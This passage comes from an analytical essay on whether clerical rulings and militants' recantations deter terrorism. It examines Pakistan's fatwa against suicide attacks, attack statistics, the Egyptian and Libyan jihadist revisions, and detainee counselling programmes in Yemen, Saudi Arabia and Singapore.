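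Two days after the video, scholars of the Deobandi school, to which the TTP itself belongs, answered Mehsud by ruling that war on the police and army was forbidden, according to The Express Tribune's *Top religious scholars issue unanimous edict against terrorism* (2023). Sixteen scholars in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, the province where the TTP is strongest, issued a separate 14-page fatwa that month, Dawn reported. On 23 January Taqi Usmani, one of the country's most eminent jurists, named the TTP and called its members rebels, according to The Express Tribune's *Those fighting against state, agencies are 'rebels'* (2023).

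The TTP responded to Usmani by releasing an old statement in which the leader of the Afghan Taliban supported its war. A week after Usmani's ruling, a suicide bomber killed more than 80 people inside a police compound in Peshawar. A commander from one TTP faction claimed the attack, but the TTP's spokesman denied responsibility. Mehsud had publicly invited scholars of his own school to correct him, but he did not stop fighting when they corrected him. He may never have meant the invitation seriously, and perhaps made it to persuade the TTP's supporters that the clerics had no good answer.

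### The exception for Palestine and Kashmir

A May 2005 edict from Pakistan also weakens the clerics' claim to a consensus. In it, 58 scholars from all of the country's schools of thought ruled against suicide attacks, but only inside Pakistan. According to Dawn's *Edict against suicide attacks* (2005), they exempted people fighting "alien occupation", as in Palestine and Kashmir. They also declared that anyone who bombed a place of worship or a public gathering ceased to be a Muslim, which was itself a form of takfir.

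Arab scholars disagreed about the Palestinian case too. Yusuf al-Qaradawi, an Egyptian preacher with a very large television audience, condemned the September 11 attacks but defended Palestinian suicide bombings as martyrdom. The grand mufti of Saudi Arabia said in 2001 that he knew of no basis for such attacks in Islamic law.

A scholar can consistently condemn suicide bombing but exempt attacks on an occupier, just as many non-Muslims distinguish resistance to occupation from other violence. But a scholar who makes this exemption concedes the militants' main point, that blowing oneself up is not always suicide. They are then left arguing about which countries are occupied, and militants can easily join that argument. The subtitle of Mehsud's history of his tribe's war runs from the British Raj to American imperialism. If Pakistan's army serves an American empire, the TTP qualifies for the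 exemption.

By 2018 the scholars no longer stated the exemption, but they hadn't withdrawn it either. Ahmad objects that the fatwa covers attacks in Pakistan but not those in Afghanistan and Kashmir. He somewhat overstates this, since a declaration published with the fatwa forbids using Pakistani soil for terrorism in other countries. But a signatory who regarded the fighting in Kashmir as jihad rather than terrorism could agree to that clause without changing his mind. Rana notes that the signatories included scholars who supported jihad in Kashmir and Afghanistan, and a few leaders of banned militant groups. Such men probably have more influence with potential recruits than an official jurist does, though they are also easier to accuse of inconsistency.

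Drafters who want thousands of signatures have a reason to keep the text vague. A New Age Islam writer complains that clerics readily sign such documents because they name no organisation. Some smaller groups of scholars have been more specific. VOA's *Islamic Scholars in Pakistan Issue Edict Against Suicide Attacks* describes an edict in which about 200 scholars named the Islamic State, the Taliban and Boko Haram.

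### The record of attacks in Pakistan

Suicide attacks in Pakistan had been falling for years before the 2018 ruling. The South Asia Terrorism Portal's *Fidayeen (Suicide Squad) Attacks in Pakistan*, an open-source count, lists 76 in 2009 and 22 in 2017. It lists 11 in 2018 up to 17 June, about the same pace as in 2017.

The Pakistan Institute for Conflict and Security Studies (PICSS), a research group in Islamabad, counted 29 suicide attacks in Pakistan in 2023 (Arab News, *Pakistan witnessed highest number of suicide attacks this year since 2014*, 2023) and 17 in 2024 (The News, *Suicide attacks drop in Pakistan despite rise in overall militant violence*, 2024). It counted 17 again in 2025 and eight in the first two months of 2026 (Dawn, 2026), then eight in July and three in August (Junaidi, *Terrorist attacks increase but fatalities decline during August*, 2026). Those four months of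 2026 had 19 suicide attacks, more than the whole of 2025.

A third organisation, the Pak Institute for Peace Studies (PIPS), counts terrorist attacks of all kinds. Its *Pakistan Security Report 2025* page gives totals for 2024 and 2025, and the yearly percentage changes imply approximate totals for 2021 to 2023.

| Year | All attacks (PIPS) | Suicide attacks (Portal) | Suicide attacks (PICSS) |
|---|---|---|---|
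| 2013 | – | 43 | – |
| 2014 | – | 25 | – |
| 2015 | – | 20 | – |
| 2016 | – | 19 | – |
| 2017 | – | 22 | – |
| 2018 (to 17 June) | – | 11 | – |
| 2021 | about 206 | – | – |
| 2022 | about 262 | – | – |
| 2023 | about 306 | – | 29 |
| 2024 | 521 | – | 17 |
| 2025 | 699 | – | 17 |
| 2026 (four months) | – | – | 19 |

The two counts of suicide attacks should not be combined into one series. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, cites the Portal for 22 suicide bombings in the first ten months of 2025, while PICSS counted 17 in the whole year. Dawn's account of PICSS's annual review, in which suicide attacks rose sharply in 2025, is also hard to reconcile with PICSS's totals, which are the same for 2024 and 2025.

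Overall violence has risen too much for differences in counting to explain. S&P Global (2019), using data from the defence publisher Jane's, reported 264 attacks in 2018, the fourth straight year of decline. PIPS counted well over twice as many in 2025. In September 2026 PICSS recorded 225 armed attacks, the most in any month for 12 years, according to Pajhwok Afghan News' *Armed attacks in Pakistan reach 12-year high in September* (2026).

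The ruling did not end the violence, and the figures can't show whether it prevented any, because too much else was happening. It would be a mistake to credit the clerics with the low numbers in 2018 and 2019 or to blame them for the later rise. S&P Global linked the decline up to 2018 to military operations that began in 2014 and drove militants out of their strongholds. In August 2021, the Afghan Taliban took Kabul, freed hundreds of TTP prisoners and gave the group a refuge in Afghanistan. The Pak Institute for Peace Studies' *Pakistan witnessed 34 per cent increase in terrorism in 2025* dates the upward trend from that takeover. A truce between the TTP and the government also collapsed in November 2022.

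There is also no comparison group, because the scholars addressed the whole country at once. Comparing districts where imams preached the ruling with districts where they did not might help, but Rana, who directs PIPS, told TRT World that the state had not used the document properly, so many potential recruits may never have heard of it. Clerics also tend to speak out when violence is increasing, as they did in January 2023, so even a helpful ruling would tend to coincide with more attacks.

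The effect of military force is just as hard to judge from the number of attacks. Pakistani forces killed a record 1,313 militants in 2025, about twice as many as the year before, yet attacks rose by a third. Few people would conclude from this alone that fighting militants has no effect.

Two changes in how militants fought look like stronger, though still doubtful, evidence that the ruling had an effect. Suicide attacks fell by 41% between 2023 and 2024 while violence as a whole rose by 40%, roughly as one would expect if suicide attacks in particular had become harder to justify. But the fall came six years after the ruling and had reversed by 2026. The TTP also began vetting its suicide attacks to avoid killing civilians in September 2018, eight months after the ruling's launch. By then, the group had already lost much of its support because of public anger over civilian deaths, and it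 kept sending suicide bombers against soldiers and police, though the scholars had equally forbidden attacks on them.

### Quetta, October 2026

On 28 October 2026, Muslim scholars and representatives of other faiths met in Quetta, the capital of Balochistan, and reaffirmed the ruling against suicide attacks. According to The Express Tribune's *Religious scholars reaffirm fatwa against suicide attacks, terrorism* (2026), they declared that nobody could take up arms against the state in the name of religion, sect "or any ideology". They also supported the army against *Fitna al-Khawarij*, the government's name for the TTP, and *Fitna al-Hindustan*, its name for all the armed groups of Balochistan, which it accuses of working for India.

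The same meeting passed a resolution honouring the army chief, Field Marshal Asim Munir, mainly for his diplomacy among Muslim countries and between the United States and Iran. In July, according to Radio Pakistan's *Religious scholars pledge support to Govt for promoting peace* (2026), clerics at a meeting chaired by the religious affairs minister had also promised the armed forces their unwavering support. These statements alone make it easy for critics to portray the clerics as the army's men.

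The larger problem is that the main Baloch groups are ethnic nationalists. The best known, the Baloch Liberation Army, justifies its suicide bombings by Balochistan's grievances against the Pakistani state, not by Islamic law. A ruling that Islam forbids suicide bombing might still trouble a devout recruit or his parents, but it does not challenge the belief that makes the attacks seem right to the group's supporters. Calling the group an Indian proxy condemns it regardless of what it does next. PIPS recommended a separate strategy for the province, including political dialogue and urgent attention to old grievances.

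Balochistan also had the most violence-linked deaths. Pakistan recorded 1,415 such deaths in the third quarter of 2026, an 83% increase, according to The Express Tribune's *A surging insurgency* (2026). Deaths in Balochistan more than tripled, from 265 to 829.

Attacks across Pakistan were already falling before the clerics met, from 61 in the week of 18 September to 21 in the week of 16 October, according to Dunya News' *Pakistan sees 66pc drop in terrorist attacks over five weeks* (2026). Had the clerics met in September, they might have received credit for the drop. On 12 November, two weeks after the meeting, attackers drove a vehicle full of explosives at a checkpoint in Mastung, a district near Quetta, and killed two civilians, according to Xinhua's *2 killed, 16 injured in suicide attack in SW Pakistan* (2026). The Baloch Liberation Army claimed a suicide bombing in the same district,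 apparently the same one, and said it had killed 18 personnel, according to an item listed beside Counter-IED Report's *Pakistan sees 34 percent increase in terrorism in 2025*. One bombing does not show that the declaration deterred nobody, but this one apparently came from a group that had never relied on the clerics' approval.

### Two rulings in Kabul

Afghan clerics have issued similar rulings under two opposed governments. In June 2018, when the Taliban were still insurgents, about 2,000 clerics met in Kabul and declared that suicide attacks were forbidden and that the war had no religious basis. A suicide bomber struck the entrance as they were leaving, and the Islamic State claimed the attack. Within days President Ashraf Ghani cited the ruling when he announced a ceasefire, and the Taliban then announced a three-day truce for the Eid holiday. They largely kept it and resumed fighting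 when it ended. The truce showed that the Taliban's leaders could restrain their fighters when they wanted to. It is much weaker evidence that the clerics had persuaded those leaders, since a holiday truce was popular and required little sacrifice.

In December 2025, when the Taliban governed Afghanistan and Pakistan was accusing them of sheltering the TTP, a large gathering of clerics in Kabul resolved that nobody should use Afghan soil to attack other countries, and that Afghans should not go abroad to fight without their leader's permission. The ruling concerned obedience and did not address the morality of suicide bombing. It also hardly applied to the TTP's many Pakistani members, who can argue that they are fighting at home. PICSS counted eight suicide attacks in Pakistan in January and February 2026, though some may have had nothing to do with Afghanistan.

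The Taliban's leader, Hibatullah Akhundzada, ought to be a better messenger than any Pakistani jurist, because Mehsud has pledged allegiance to him. *Afghan Taliban's religious principles & TTP's contradictions* (Khan, 2026), a Pakistani newspaper column, draws on a book attributed to Hibatullah. The book discourages raising arms against fellow Muslims and calling a Muslim an infidel merely for sinning. It also advises against rebelling against rulers unless they order something contrary to Islam, an exception the TTP can claim.

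Hibatullah's own career also weakens the message. An interviewer asked a Taliban representative whether a fatwa from Hibatullah could deter the TTP from trying to overthrow an elected republic, as the Taliban had done. According to Amu TV, the representative replied that he had seen no foreign interference in choosing leaders and that people were organising their own elections. He seems to have meant that Pakistan, unlike the Afghan republic, was not under occupation. If so, his case against the TTP depended on the same exception that the Pakistani scholars had made for Palestine and Kashmir.

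### Experiments on clerical authority

Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can randomly choose who hears a cleric. The most relevant experiment took place in Maiduguri, the Nigerian city where the jihadist group Boko Haram began. In *Trusted authorities can change minds and shift norms during conflict*, Blair, Littman and colleagues (2021) tested whether a cleric could persuade people to accept former fighters as neighbours.

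They recruited 1,452 Muslim adults from 67 neighbourhoods and camps for displaced people. Each participant gathered a few relatives or neighbours to listen to a radio recording, since people there usually listen in groups. In the recording played to 699 participants, a well-known sheikh explained what Islamic texts teach about forgiveness, announced that he forgave repentant fighters and asked his followers to do the same. The other 753 heard a placebo message about hygiene from someone who was not a religious leader. Interviewers then described a young man who had willingly joined Boko Haram and now wanted to come home.

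Of those who heard the placebo, 60% would let him stay in the community, compared with 70% of those who heard the sheikh (95% confidence interval for the difference, 5 to 15 percentage points). The sheikh's listeners were also more willing to trade with the man or invite him to a wedding, and more likely to think their neighbours would accept him. This is a large change for one short recording, especially as 67% of the participants had lost a relative to Boko Haram. Their anger and fear did not change, which Blair and colleagues take as a sign that people were not just giving the answers they thought the interviewers wanted.

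The researchers measured all this immediately afterward, and safety concerns prevented them from returning to see whether it lasted. They asked people what they would do but did not observe their behavior. They also cannot separate the sheikh's influence from that of the scripture he quoted.

The more important limit for deterrence is that the sheikh asked civilians to forgive, while the Pakistani scholars asked militants not to kill. In Maiduguri, 97% of the placebo group trusted their religious leaders, whereas the TTP's recruits have heard that the scholars are frauds. Forgiveness could still affect fighters' choices indirectly. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Improving Community Acceptance of Returnees from Boko Haram in Nigeria* points out that fighters who expect rejection at home may stay with the group even if they would rather leave. By making a welcome more likely, a sheikh gives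 them a better alternative to attacking, which condemnation alone does not do. The experiment did not test whether any fighter heard about the change in civilians' attitudes or acted on it.

The results on extremism itself are less encouraging. Blair and colleagues cite an experiment by Grossman, Nomikos and Siddiqui in which religious leaders' messages did not change the attitudes of adolescents in Burkina Faso to violent extremism.

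*Clerics and Scriptures* (2017), by Condra, Isaqzadeh and Linardi, reports an experiment in Afghanistan that tested the effect of a cleric's position separately from that of scripture. The same cleric asked day labourers for donations to a hospital, sometimes in ordinary clothes and sometimes in clerical dress. When he wore ordinary clothes, 50% gave something and 17% made large contributions. When he wore clerical dress, 83% gave, but the average gift did not rise because most gave the smallest amount possible. When he also recited verses from the Qur'an, about as many people gave and more of them gave generously. Labourers with formal education seemed less responsive to his position.

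Giving to a hospital, an uncontroversial cause, is very different from leaving an armed group. But the labourers' small gifts suggest that people may obey a cleric only when doing so requires little sacrifice. A recruit who refuses to carry out an attack may lose his friends, his income and possibly his life, so a cleric probably needs to convince him that scripture forbids the attack. That is harder when the recruit has already learned a different reading from someone he trusts more.

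## Recantations by militants and religious counselling in prison

A recruit who dismisses government clerics may still listen to the men who taught him that killing was lawful. Between 1997 and 2009, leaders of three jihadist groups in Egypt and Libya publicly recanted arguments they had once used to justify violence. Most of these men wrote in prison, so critics could argue that they had been coerced.

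### Why a former militant is harder to dismiss

The credibility of a condemnation depends on who makes it. A sceptical recruit assumes that a government cleric would condemn bombing even if it were lawful, so he learns almost nothing when the cleric does. A commander who has fought for 20 years risks losing his friends and his reputation by admitting that he was wrong, so he probably wouldn't say it unless he believed it.

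Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes this more precise. Suppose a recruit is 90% confident that a bombing is lawful. Let $x$ be the chance, in his eyes, that a particular critic would condemn the bombing if it were lawful, and $y$ the chance that the critic would condemn it if it were not. After hearing the condemnation, his confidence should be

$$\frac{0.9x}{0.9x + 0.1y}.$$

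With some invented numbers:

| Critic | Would condemn it if lawful ($x$) | Would condemn it if unlawful ($y$) | Recruit's confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government cleric | 90% | 95% | 90% |
| Veteran militant, free | 5% | 50% | 47% |
| Veteran militant, in prison | 60% | 90% | 86% |

The recruit in the earlier example needed to be more than 75% confident to go ahead. Of these three critics, only the free veteran lowers his confidence enough to stop him. The prisoner is a little more persuasive than the cleric, but the recruit suspects that the prisoner would say anything to get out.

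This reasoning applies to a recruit who can't judge the argument himself. A recruit who knows some Islamic law can check the critic's citations, and the critic's imprisonment doesn't make a sound citation any weaker.

### Arguing from the law of jihad

The American sociologist Paul Kamolnick wanted counterterrorism officials to use such citations. In *Delegitimizing Al-Qaeda* (2012), a monograph for the US Army War College, he proposes a "jihad-realist" approach. Most campaigns against al-Qaeda's ideas promoted a moderate Islam in which jihad is mainly a spiritual struggle. Kamolnick thinks moderates have never refuted the legal case for a lasting duty of armed jihad, and that the recruits who care most about religious law know this. He would therefore concede the duty and argue that al-Qaeda breaks the rules that govern it.

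The rules he lists come from the writings of militants and conservative scholars. Fighters may not target civilians. A man needs permission from his parents and creditors to join an offensive jihad. A Muslim admitted to a foreign country has in effect accepted a pact of security with it, so he may not attack the people there. An oath of allegiance to a ruler is binding, and bin Laden broke his oath to the Taliban's leader, Mullah Omar, by provoking the United States into invading Afghanistan.

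The approach concedes that armed jihad is a duty, so a recruit who accepts every one of these rules could still decide to fight American soldiers in Iraq. Some of the rules also depend on circumstances. One forbids offensive jihad while Muslims are too weak to win, which gives no reason for restraint to a group that thinks it has become strong enough.

Kamolnick also recognizes that a prohibition doesn't resolve the recruit's grievances. He quotes online replies to a letter in which the Saudi cleric Salman al-Oudah condemned terrorism without exceptions. One reader liked the letter but asked what options Muslims had for resisting oppression, and others shared this concern.

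He advises Washington to stay out of sight, because the rulings carry authority only if readers believe no outside interest lies behind them. The recantations he draws on came largely from the prisons of Arab governments, so readers already had some reason to doubt their independence.

### The Gama'a Islamiyya

The Gama'a Islamiyya, or Islamic Group, was Egypt's largest armed Islamist movement in the 1980s and 1990s. It helped assassinate President Anwar Sadat in 1981 and fought an insurgency against his successor, Hosni Mubarak, from 1992. In July 1997 its imprisoned founders, known as the historical leaders, declared a unilateral ceasefire. The ceasefire surprised the government and many of the group's own commanders, according to *A World Without Jihad* (Ashour 2008), a doctoral thesis based partly on interviews with militants and security officers.

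The ceasefire did not hold at first. Some leaders abroad rejected it, and in November 1997 gunmen killed 62 people, most of them foreign tourists, at a temple in Luxor. The leadership abroad had accepted it by March 1999. Ashour found no attacks by the group's fugitives after Luxor.

The historical leaders set out the new doctrine later, in four books published in 2002. They then spent ten months touring Egypt's prisons to explain the books, with the government's permission. They first met the middle-ranking commanders and then held assemblies of up to 2,000 prisoners, who could question the leaders. By 2007 the group had produced about 25 volumes, including two that criticized al-Qaeda.

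The leaders argued mainly that jihad is a means to an end, and becomes forbidden when it does more harm than good. They used their own record as evidence. They had gone to war in the early 1990s partly to free 2,000 imprisoned members, and by the middle of the decade 20,000 were in prison. They had also fought for the right to preach, but were banned from it completely. Hamzawy (2010) likewise describes a careful weighing of harms and benefits in the Egyptian revisions that effectively rules out violence.

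Most members obeyed. Ashour estimates that the process removed more than 15,000 people from the jihadist movement without a significant split. Rifa'i Taha, who headed the group's council abroad, had signed bin Laden's 1998 declaration of war on "Jews and Crusaders". The leaders in prison told him to withdraw his name. He did so within a week, but they replaced him anyway. Three other well-known figures quit, and one of them later announced that he and another had joined al-Qaeda.

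### Whether the doctrine caused the peace

The historical leaders said that religious study had changed their minds, according to The Nation's *Egypt's Islamist Dilemma*. But they had stopped fighting almost five years before they published the results. A commentary on the website Middle East Transparent says that, as a general rule, practice comes before theory for militant Islamists, "if indeed theory enters the equation at all".

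By 1997 the group was losing. Its members were dying in prison from beatings and disease, and the authorities had banned family visits for years. Mamdouh Yusuf, who had run its military wing, told an interviewer that these things would not have happened if God had been on their side, so something must have been theologically wrong with the decision to fight.

Political scientists Blaydes and Rubin (2008), in *Ideological Reorientation and Counterterrorism*, concede that they cannot separate the effect of the new doctrine from that of repression and the government's other measures. They still find the Egyptian case "highly suggestive" that changing beliefs may work better than rival approaches in the long run. They also conclude that a religious group's ideology is "endogenous and flexible", meaning that it responds to the group's circumstances. This is encouraging for efforts to change doctrine,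 but it also means that the restraint may come from the circumstances rather than the doctrine.

The doctrine may still have helped to maintain the ceasefire, though it did not cause it. When the ceasefire began, many prisoners complied only because of who had ordered it. Yusuf said he "was not convinced at all" but had no choice. Another member said he had taken up arms on God's orders and should not lay them down on human orders unless the leaders could prove their case theologically. If the leaders had never explained the order, prisoners might have stopped obeying it once the government started releasing them. According to an unnamed security official, only about 2,000 of the group's 15,000 detainees were left by April 2006, so thousands of men could have fought again but apparently did not.

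They also had other reasons not to. The government had ended the beatings in most prisons, let families visit and released members in stages, and the leaders announced pensions for the armed wing. Prisoners who saw others going home could infer that obedience would improve their own chances of release.

In Algeria, the Islamic Salvation Army, which was fighting to restore the elections that the military had cancelled, also declared a ceasefire in 1997. According to Ashour, its leaders persuaded about 7,000 fighters to disarm without a split, although they produced no books of revised doctrine. The rival Armed Islamic Group faced similar repression and received similar offers, but no leader had enough authority to take the whole group out of the war. Some factions accepted the peace, others fought until the army destroyed them, and one breakaway group eventually joined al-Qaeda.

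On this evidence, a group can stop fighting without a new doctrine, and a leader whom members will obey may matter more. Ashour gives four causes of success: charismatic leadership, state repression, inducements, and discussion within the group and with outsiders. Charisma is the weak point in this explanation, because a leader may be called charismatic only because his men obeyed him. Ashour has independent evidence of the leaders' standing, however. The group had long trained its recruits to treat obedience as part of faith, and prisoners kissed the leaders' hands at the assemblies.

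The messenger also seems to have mattered. From 1988 to 1994, scholars from al-Azhar tried to persuade the group that its violence was un-Islamic, using much the same theological arguments that its leaders later adopted. Members ignored them, and militants threatened independent preachers who tried to do the same. Yusuf later said that he and his comrades had heard all the arguments before and accepted them from the historical leaders "because we know their history". The comparison is imperfect because the group still hoped to win when the scholars addressed it and had already lost when the leaders did. Still, Yusuf had rejected the ceasefire in 1997, when the group was just as beaten, and he changed his mind after hearing the leaders in person.

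This creates a problem for governments that try to destroy a group by killing its leaders. Egypt imprisoned and tortured the Gama'a's founders but did not execute them. One former Islamist leader thought Egypt had kept them alive deliberately, and asked Ashour who would have ordered the members to lay down their arms if the founders had been dead.

### Dr Fadl and Zawahiri

Egypt's second armed group, al-Jihad, was harder to stop. It consisted of secret cells, and by 2007 its prisoners belonged to more than seven factions with separate commanders. Several of them had called for an end to violence in the preceding decade, but no commander could speak for the others.

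Sayyid Imam al-Sharif, better known as Dr Fadl, had led al-Jihad from 1987 to 1993, before Ayman al-Zawahiri, and had written two of the jihadist movement's standard works, one of them 1,100 pages long. *Al Qaeda's Sharia Crisis* (Kamolnick, 2013) quotes an exiled member of al-Jihad as saying that nobody could utter a word after Dr Fadl had spoken, "not even Al-Zawahiri himself". In 2007 he was serving a life sentence in Egypt. He toured the prisons with the leaders of the Gama'a, and in November an Egyptian newspaper began to serialize his new book, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Leading Egyptian Jihadist Sayyid Imam Renounces Violence*.

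Dr Fadl still held that jihad was a duty and that Muslims should strive for an Islamic state, but he accused al-Qaeda of "killing in masse". Kamolnick counts ten legal charges, several of which concern the status of ordinary Western civilians. Zawahiri had argued that a citizen who pays taxes to an infidel state fights with his money and may therefore be killed. Dr Fadl replied that taxes are compulsory, and that the same reasoning would permit killing hundreds of millions of Muslims in India, Russia, Europe and the United States, whose governments have also fought Muslims.

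Dr Fadl also rejected al-Qaeda's argument about human shields. Classical jurists sometimes allowed an army to attack an enemy sheltering behind Muslim captives if the alternative was catastrophe. Al-Qaeda had stretched this exception to cover Muslims who happened to be near its bombs. Dr Fadl answered that the exception applies only in a desperate defensive war, whereas al-Qaeda chose when and where to attack and could have postponed its operations without harm. He also accused Zawahiri of quoting only the first half of a Qur'anic verse on retaliation and leaving out the command to fear God and show restraint.

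By early 2008 most of al-Jihad's factions had accepted the revisions. Two small factions in prison refused, as did the one that Zawahiri had already taken into al-Qaeda. But al-Jihad had last fought the Egyptian government in 1995, so there was little violence left for the book to end. The real test was whether it would influence al-Qaeda, and the Taipei Times (2007) reported that nobody was predicting an end to suicide bombings in Iraq or Afghanistan.

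Zawahiri at first joked about fax machines in Egyptian prisons. In March 2008 he published *The Exoneration*, a 188-page rebuttal of Dr Fadl, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda's al-Zawahiri Repudiates Dr. Fadl's "Rationalization of Jihad"*. Dr Fadl replied with a second book, the *Denudation*, which attacked al-Qaeda's leaders personally. According to the summary in Jihadica's *The Denudation Of The Exoneration*, he wrote that they had provoked an invasion of Afghanistan that obliged every Muslim there to fight, and had then fled dressed as women.

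The Federation of American Scientists' *Ideological Conflict Puts Al Qaeda on the Defensive* quotes an assessment that al-Qaeda's senior leaders spent nearly half their airtime in 2008 defending the group's legitimacy. Dr Fadl was only one of their critics, and they were also worried about their popularity after killing so many Muslims. Still, their response suggests that they thought some of their audience cared about Islamic law. It does not show that they held back from any attack. Leaders who fear losing supporters over a bombing can either cancel it or defend it better, and Zawahiri responded with a written defence.

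### The Libyan Islamic Fighting Group

Libyan veterans of the Afghan war founded the Libyan Islamic Fighting Group to overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. Their insurgency in the 1990s killed 165 officials and more than 170 of the group's own members, according to *The Limits of Reconciliation* (Fitzgerald and Badi, 2020), which draws on interviews with several of the main participants in the later talks. The group tried several times to assassinate Gaddafi but says it never targeted civilians. By the end of the decade, the army had nearly destroyed it inside Libya. Before the September 11 attacks, the group's council met in Kabul and suspended operations in Libya for three years, though the group would still have killed Gaddafi given the chance.

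After September 11 the group's leaders lost their refuge in Afghanistan, and American and British intelligence helped deliver several of them to Gaddafi. Talks began in prison in late 2005. Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam sponsored the talks, and Ali Sallabi, an Islamist scholar who had been a prisoner, mediated. Sallabi counted more than 60 sessions and said the prisoners could use over 12,000 books, including the Egyptian revisions.

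Six of the group's leaders wrote *Corrective Studies*, a 417-page work that appeared in 2009. One of them, Sami al-Saadi, had written the group's founding manifesto, which called armed jihad an individual duty for every Muslim. The new book calls it a communal duty, which lapses for everyone else once enough people perform it. It also rejects armed revolt against Muslim rulers, warns against judging who is a true Muslim, and forbids killing women, children, the elderly, priests and traders. But it lists Palestine, Iraq and Afghanistan among "the places of jihad today". The American ambassador said he would be troubled if this meant Libyans were free to fight as long as they did so abroad.

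The authors could consult members in the prison and abroad, most of whom accepted the book. The group had already stopped fighting in Libya, so the book, like the Egyptian ones, explained an existing peace. In March 2010 the government released 214 prisoners, including the group's leader, Abdelhakim Belhaj, but kept three of the six authors in prison until 16 February 2011.

The uprising against Gaddafi was starting that week, and former members of the group soon joined it. Belhaj became the rebels' military commander in Tripoli. A former regime official concluded that the prisoners had been ready to drop their revisions as soon as they saw a chance to fight. Saadi answered that the book had never offered "absolute words at any time and in any place", and that people could defend themselves when the government was shooting them with anti-aircraft guns.

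Both accounts are plausible. Saadi was describing a real change in circumstances, and the regime had already broken its promise to free all the authors. But the book had told Muslims to answer bad rulers with patience, advocacy and dialogue, and Gaddafi's brutality was well known when they wrote it. In 2009 they gave up a war they couldn't win, and they returned to it when it became winnable. Their new attitude to politics did last. After Gaddafi fell, several of the leaders, who had once taught that democracy was forbidden, founded parties, ran for election or served in government.

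The book's effect on other militants is much less certain. In the Combating Terrorism Center's *LIFG Revisions Posing Critical Challenge to Al-Qa`ida*, the journalist Paul Cruickshank called it the most significant critique of al-Qaeda yet from jihadist circles. Algeria, Morocco and Mauritania circulated it among prisoners, and the leader of a Moroccan jihadist faction endorsed it from his cell. Noman Benotman, a former commander who had helped with the talks, predicted that al-Qaeda would be finished in the Middle East and North Africa within about five years. The researcher Alison Pargeter expected young militants to ignore the views of older men from failed movements. Later events fit Pargeter's prediction better. In 2015 the Islamic State, which had grown out of al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch, captured the Libyan city of Sirte.

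Cruickshank fairly pointed out that the level of violence should be compared with what it would have been without the book. The group might have used anger over the Iraq war to recruit a new generation of Libyans, but its leaders chose to negotiate. Nobody can measure how many attacks those recruits would have carried out.

### Writing from a cell

Hani al-Sibai, an Egyptian militant living in London, attacked both sets of prison writings. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Imprisoned Leader of Egypt's Islamic Jihad Challenges al-Qaeda*, he said Dr Fadl had written under duress, perhaps in return for visits or a shorter sentence. He said the Libyan book came from "the kitchens of tyrants". He had good grounds to suspect coercion in the Libyan case. Libyan courts sentenced three of the six authors to death while the talks were going on, and officials reminded them of the court cases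 when they hesitated.

Some of what the prisoners did is hard to explain by coercion alone. In 2009 an official asked the Libyans to sign a declaration of loyalty to Gaddafi. They refused, and one said he would rather spend another 20 years in prison. In the terms of the table above, refusing made their recantation more believable because it showed that they would not say just anything to get out. Members who lived freely in Britain also supported the talks. *Reflections On Jihad (2009)* describes a statement in which some of them criticized al-Qaeda for random bombings and for targeting civilians. But one member abroad recalled that hardliners who disliked the revisions went along with them to get their friends released.

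Defenders of the recantations also cite al-Qaeda's reaction. They argue that if nobody believed Dr Fadl, Zawahiri had no need to write 188 pages against him. That is reasonable, but al-Qaeda's leaders never officially answered the Libyan book, and Benotman took their silence as a sign that they feared drawing attention to it. If both a reply and silence are taken as signs that a recantation hurt al-Qaeda, then its reaction is weak evidence of whether one did.

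### Counselling detainees one at a time

Libya had first tried persuading prisoners individually, because officials did not want to recognize the group by negotiating with it. Fitzgerald and Badi call the results "piecemeal at best". Other governments have relied on individual persuasion, partly because many of their detainees had no leader who could persuade them all at once.

In 2002, Yemen began a programme in which clerics led by a judge, Hamoud al-Hitar, challenged detainees to defend their views from the Qur'an. The clerics would join the detainees if the detainees won, but detainees who lost would have to give up violence. They debated whether Yemen's government was un-Islamic and whether Muslims could kill foreigners the government had admitted. The government released more than 300 people before the programme lapsed in 2005, and some of them reportedly went to fight in Iraq. As in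 Libya, a man could accept that he must not attack his own country and still seek to fight abroad.

Saudi Arabia's programme, which began in 2004, is much larger. Clerics discuss with each detainee who has the authority to declare jihad, when a Muslim may call another an unbeliever, and what a Muslim owes his ruler. Psychologists assess the detainee, and the state may pay his family a stipend, find him a job or help him marry. Since 2003, volunteer clerics in Singapore have counselled detainees from Jemaah Islamiyah, a Southeast Asian group linked to al-Qaeda. The clerics dispute the idea that a Muslim cannot live faithfully in a secular state, and they argue that an oath to the group's leader does not bind anyone to commit a crime. Community organizations support the detainees' families.

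Saudi officials at first claimed that only 1% or 2% of those released had reoffended, and Singapore has reported very few relapses. In 2009, however, the Saudi government published a list of 85 wanted militants, 11 of whom had gone through the Saudi programme after returning from the American prison at Guantánamo Bay. The following year a Saudi official put the relapse rate at about 20% for Guantánamo returnees and just under 10% for other participants.

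Even an accurate rate would be weak evidence of the counselling's effect, because officials choose whom to release. Suppose a government holds 1,000 detainees, 100 of whom would return to violence if released. Its interrogators identify 80 of these and keep them in prison. Of the 920 it releases, 20 reoffend, or about 2%. The government can then report a 98% success rate even if the clerics changed no one's mind.

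Surveillance makes the figures even harder to interpret. A released prisoner who knows that the police are watching him may avoid reoffending for that reason alone. In Saudi Arabia and Singapore, he also knows that the authorities can detain him again without much legal difficulty. But the police are also more likely to catch him if he does reoffend, which raises the recorded rate.

Benefits for families create a similar problem. A released man whose relatives depend on a state stipend has something to lose by fighting, whatever he now thinks of jihad. In the earlier model, the stipend increases $V$, the value of not attacking, while the clerics try to reduce $B$, the value he places on a successful attack. Governments provide both together, so we can't tell which one worked, and the low rates are not evidence for delegitimization in particular.

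Some governments have not collected enough information to make even these comparisons. Christopher Boucek, an American researcher who had studied the Saudi and Yemeni programmes, watched Libya's mass release in March 2010. Fitzgerald and Badi quote his account, in which he called the release "the emptying of a prison" and said that officials could not tell him how they had decided that prisoners were ready or how they would follow them up.

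Later research has not filled the gap. *Counter-radicalisation case management interventions (2025)*, a systematic review, covers 47 studies of programmes that assess people at risk of violent extremism and arrange individual support for them. The studies provide a good deal of evidence about how to run such programmes, including the value of knowledgeable staff, adequate money and cooperation between agencies. They do not establish whether the programmes reduce violence, because robust impact evaluations are still missing. A government could learn more by randomly assigning religious counselling among detainees already approved for release, while giving all of them the same supervision and family support.

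## Loss of supporters after the killing of civilians

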